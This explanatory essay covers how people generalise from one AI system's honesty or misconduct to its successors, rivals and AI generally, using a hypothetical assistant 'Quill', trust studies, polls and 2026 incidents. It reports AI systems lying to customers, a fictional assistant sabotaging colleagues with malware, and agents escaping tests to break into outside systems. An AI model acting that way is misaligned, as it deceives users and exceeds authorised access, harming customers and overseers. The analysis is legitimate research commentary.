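*In June 2026, with its standard safeguards on, Quill 4 was honest in 96% of 10,000 ordinary conversations in English, and in 60% of 1,000 in which users pressed it to mislead.*

Each detail makes a particular mistake less likely.

| Detail | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Version: Quill 4 | Relying on Quill 5, or on a retrained copy, because of these tests |
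| Setting: standard safeguards, English, ordinary and pressured conversations | Expecting the same honesty from the weights alone, in another language or from clients who want it to lie |
| Rate: 96% and 60% | Inferring from "honest" that it hardly ever lies, whatever the user wants |
| Date: June 2026 | Assuming that later changes to the product can't have affected the result |

Unlike "Quill is honest," the rewritten claim also gives a customer a rate she can use in calculations. If she has 25 ordinary conversations in English and they are independent, the chance that Quill is honest in all of them is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%.

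But the rewriting also drops the generic's suggestion that Quill's honesty will continue and that there is a reason for it, and both may be true. If the developer trains every version towards the same standard and withholds those that fail, a buyer would want to know this, and she can't learn it from a rate for June. The past tense may even suggest that Quill is no longer honest. One participant in the study by Peters and colleagues complained that "was effective" could imply that a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not". To give the buyer this information, the evaluator would have to add a second sentence about how the developer works and defend it with different evidence.

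Figures on how often a model is honest can't set a standard either. When a manager tells her engineers that Quill doesn't lie to customers, they understand that they must fix something. If she told them that Quill 4 was honest in 96% of ordinary conversations, they might think she was pleased.

The rewritten claim also treats all lies alike. A false compliment on a poem and a false statement about a cancellation fee each count as one dishonest conversation. A person who calls Quill honest may have given these lies different weights, as we do when we call a friend honest even though she always says she likes her presents. The evaluator could report serious lies separately, but her sentence is already too long for most people to remember. Her readers will probably shorten it when they repeat it, many of them to "Quill is honest".

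When people use a short generic sentence, it may help to mention the exceptions first. Leslie and others (2011) found that adults judged statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" true 51% of the time. When the experimenters first asked about the exceptions, such as whether male ducks lay eggs, the figure fell to 19%. Leslie thinks the original mistake occurs because people process "all" as if it were a generic, while Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and her colleagues think people interpret "all ducks" as meaning only the relevant ones. Under either explanation, people were much less likely to overlook male ducks when they had just thought about them. The evaluator might therefore write first that Quill 4 lied in 40% of the conversations in which users pressed it to, and then that it is honest in ordinary use.

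## How one system's conduct affects trust in its family and in AI

People also reason from one act to a general claim. Suppose Quill 4 tells a customer that her broadband contract has no cancellation fee, and she later finds the fee on her bill. She might conclude that Quill 4 lies about fees, that Quill lies, or that AI can't be trusted. The lie is much weaker evidence for the two broader conclusions than for the first. If she repeats a broader one, her listeners may expect even more lies than she does, because people who hear a generic statement often infer a higher rate than they would require to accept the statement themselves.

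### An assistant that sabotages its office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on how far one assistant's wrongdoing affects opinions of other assistants. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant with a deadline, described as either a chatbot or a person. In one version of the story, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law, and how likely assistants of that sort were to do them.

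In the second experiment, 684 people read much the same story, but the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated both AIs and humans in general.

| Group rated | After the ordinary act | After the sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

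In the first experiment, the sabotage made people think worse of both chatbot and human assistants, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The sabotage accounted for 13% of the variation in these ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.13). In the second experiment, sabotage by an AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human had no detectable effect on opinions of humans in general (partial eta squared = 0.06 for the sabotage and 0.04 for the difference between AIs and humans). People who had read about the AI saboteur also thought that AIs in general deserved less moral concern (3.65, compared with 4.28).

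Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the ratings allow a milder interpretation. Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans in general. People already know that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learn little about humanity from one more example. They know much less about what AIs do, so one example can reasonably change their opinion of AIs more. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, and also that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, but they didn't test either. Between the experiments, they also named the assistant, broadened the group and asked everyone about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could explain why the effect on opinions of humans disappeared.

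People distinguished Ezal from other AIs to some extent. The sabotage raised their rating of Ezal the AI by 2.79 points, about two and a half times as much as it raised their rating of AIs in general.

An invented story is a limited guide to how people react when a real system misbehaves. The story stated that the assistant acted intentionally, which people often dispute in real cases. Participants gave their ratings immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. They read about one misdeed in one kind of workplace, and none read about an assistant that did something admirable. The researchers also excluded 16% of the people they recruited for the first experiment and 21% for the second, many because they were wrong about whether the assistant was a human or an AI, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive. Since Ezal had no developer, the results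 can't show whether people would blame a developer's other products more than a competitor's.

### Failures of government algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used stories closer to real events. In one of its 13 studies, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In half the copies an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and in the other half a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider fairly small. The difference was almost the same in a nationally representative sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in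 technology (0.34).

They think the reason is that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In another study, participants rated algorithms that do this sort of work as 0.96 standard deviations more similar to one another than people who do it. Those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge generalised just as much as the others.

In another study, the researchers told some participants that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person in the same condition. The effect also disappeared when people heard that the second algorithm would only assist a human who would make the final decision.

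Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so some of the difference between algorithms and people could come from participants' existing opinions of each. The contractor study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ. But telling participants this came close to giving them the right answer, and newspaper readers rarely get such a clear explanation of who built what.

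The failures could affect what people do as well as what they think. People who read about an algorithm's mistakes with disability benefits said they would be less likely to apply for such benefits themselves than people who read about a person's mistakes (by 0.27 standard deviations). Someone could therefore miss out on benefits they are entitled to because of an error in a system they would never have dealt with.

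### Within one product and between brands

More recent work shows that opinions also spread within a single product. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. People who finished one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher started the next, a different kind of task, with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, so someone who should have gone from 90% to 70% would typically have stopped at about 80%. A customer who has watched Quill correct her spelling perfectly may therefore trust it too much about fees, and be slow to change her mind when it gets one wrong.

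Opinions can also spread between unrelated products. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, *One Bad Apple* (2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use others. De Freitas (2025) warns companies about this effect in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*. Wang and Laufer (2025) describe five ways a crisis over generative AI can spread from one organisation to others in its sector, though they argue from cases and a general model of crises.

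Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with brands in a study of 299 people. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to repeat an algorithm's mistake (5.14 out of 7) than another brand was to repeat a brand's (4.21). They mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. An AI company fits both categories, because its brand is the name of an algorithm. Customers may distrust Quill's rivals too if they think of the lie about the fee as something the algorithm did, but that distrust may spread less if they think of it as the company's decision.

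However, people don't see all AI as the same. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that participants rated 14 kinds of AI differently on mental and moral qualities. But a chatbot and a self-driving car are easier to tell apart than Quill 4 and Quill 5. None of these studies tested what Quill's developer would most want to know, which is whether one system's failure lowers trust in the same developer's next version more than it lowers trust in a rival's system.

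### When one act is good evidence

If a bank clerk lies to a customer about a fee, the clerk at the next desk may still be honest, because the two have different characters even though they share an employer and perhaps the same training. Two instances of Quill 4 run on the same weights, so if one lies about the fee, asking the other is more like asking the first clerk again on another day, when he has no memory of what he said.

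Suppose the customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a version has a habit of concealing fees. A version with the habit lies in 60% of conversations about fees, and one without it lies in 2%. Before she has any evidence, she should expect a lie in (0.1 × 60) + (0.9 × 2) = 7.8% of these conversations.

Then one instance of Quill 4 lies to her. The probability that Quill 4 has the habit rises to 0.06/0.078, or about 77%, and she should expect another instance to lie about 47% of the time. For a different system, the answer depends on s, the chance that it shares whatever determines whether Quill 4 has the habit:

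expected rate of lies = s × 47% + (1 − s) × 7.8%

| System she deals with next | Assumed value of s | Lies she should expect about fees |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of Quill 4 | 1 | 47% |
| Quill 5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| A rival's model | 0.1 | 12% |

The values of s are guesses, but their order is reasonable. Quill 5 has new weights, but the same developer probably trained it in a similar way. A rival has a different developer, but it may have learned from much of the same text and with similar methods. Ignoring Quill 4's lie altogether when choosing a rival would therefore be a mistake, though a smaller one than assuming that the rival lies just as often.

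The value of s isn't always 1 for two instances, because the first may have lied on a company's instructions or after a jailbreak. The customer needs to know which version of Quill lied and why, but she usually knows neither.

Even when a model's weights and instructions stay the same, one kind of failure may be a poor guide to others. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) argues that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as they do. When it fails at something easy for humans, they infer that it must be bad at harder things too, which is often wrong. People may make a similar mistake about character. We expect someone who lies about small things to lie about money too, but a model that always praises bad poems might still be scrupulous about contracts.

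### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from more than one developer got into outside systems without authorisation. In a case that OpenAI revealed over the summer, its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

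These acts are good evidence of what the same models would do in a similar test with the same faults, but weaker evidence of what they do for ordinary customers, whose requests don't usually involve hacking practice. They are also only indirect evidence about honesty, since a system can break into a computer without lying to anyone.

The figure of 700 shows that agents in the same test can behave differently. But METR found that the agents had been exchanging messages, and some may have joined because others did, so the figure doesn't represent 700 independent pieces of evidence.

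Because three Anthropic models were involved, it is less likely that one version's weights were the whole cause. The models may have had similar training, but they were also all run in misconfigured tests, and we can't tell from the number of models which mattered more. Incidents at two developers are better evidence for a claim about AI agents in general than two incidents at one developer would be, but the claim they support is still narrow, roughly that capable agents sometimes go beyond their limits in cybersecurity tests. A developer with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may have run fewer tests or disclosed less.

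### What polls can show

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported ended on 20 September, after these disclosures. Of 1,277 American adults, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. These questions were about AI or AI companies in general, so they don't measure whether people lost trust in OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

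Surveys that did name companies came before the disclosures. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a release from an advisory firm, reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and 10% chose Google, the most for any company. More voters viewed OpenAI and Anthropic negatively than positively, while the reverse was true of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of ten leading AI brands had lost net trust over a year, while Google's Gemini had gained six points.

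The hacking may not have caused the three-point rise between August and September. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Other news may also have contributed, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the risk of human extinction and calls from AI companies themselves for a slowdown. Opinion had also been getting worse before any of this. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac poll from the spring in which 55% said AI did more harm than good in daily life, up from 44% a year earlier. Trust in the information AI gives had hardly changed over the same period, so the two attitudes don't always move together.

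Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people about named companies before and after an incident. Researchers could better test whether the incident itself changed opinions by giving accurate reports of it to randomly chosen people and comparing their trust with everyone else's.

### Trusting or distrusting the wrong version

A company that judges a new model by an earlier one in the same family may trust it too much or too little. Suppose Quill 4 lies in 2% of conversations about fees, and a bank moves to Quill 5 without testing it because "Quill is honest". If Quill 5 lies in 20% of them, the bank's customers will hear 2,000 lies in 10,000 such conversations instead of 200. Suppose instead that Quill 4 lies in 20% and Quill 5 in 2%. A bank that rejects Quill 5 because Quill 4 lied so often, and buys a rival that lies in 6%, exposes its customers to 600 lies instead of 200.

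A developer has an interest in encouraging misplaced trust in a new version and correcting misplaced distrust. It reuses the old name partly so that customers will carry their trust over. When the old version behaves badly, the developer will want to say that the new one is quite different, and Longoni's study of contractors suggests that people may believe it. Sometimes the claim will be true. But the developer should be able to point to what it changed and to tests of the new version, since reusing the name suggested that the versions were alike.

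The bank could also test Quill 5 itself, by giving it twenty contracts whose fees the bank already knows and asking about each one as a customer would. If Quill 5 lies in 20% of such conversations, the chance that it tells no lies in all twenty is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A version that lies in only 2% would still lie at least once about a third of the time, so after a single lie the bank should test more contracts before it decides.
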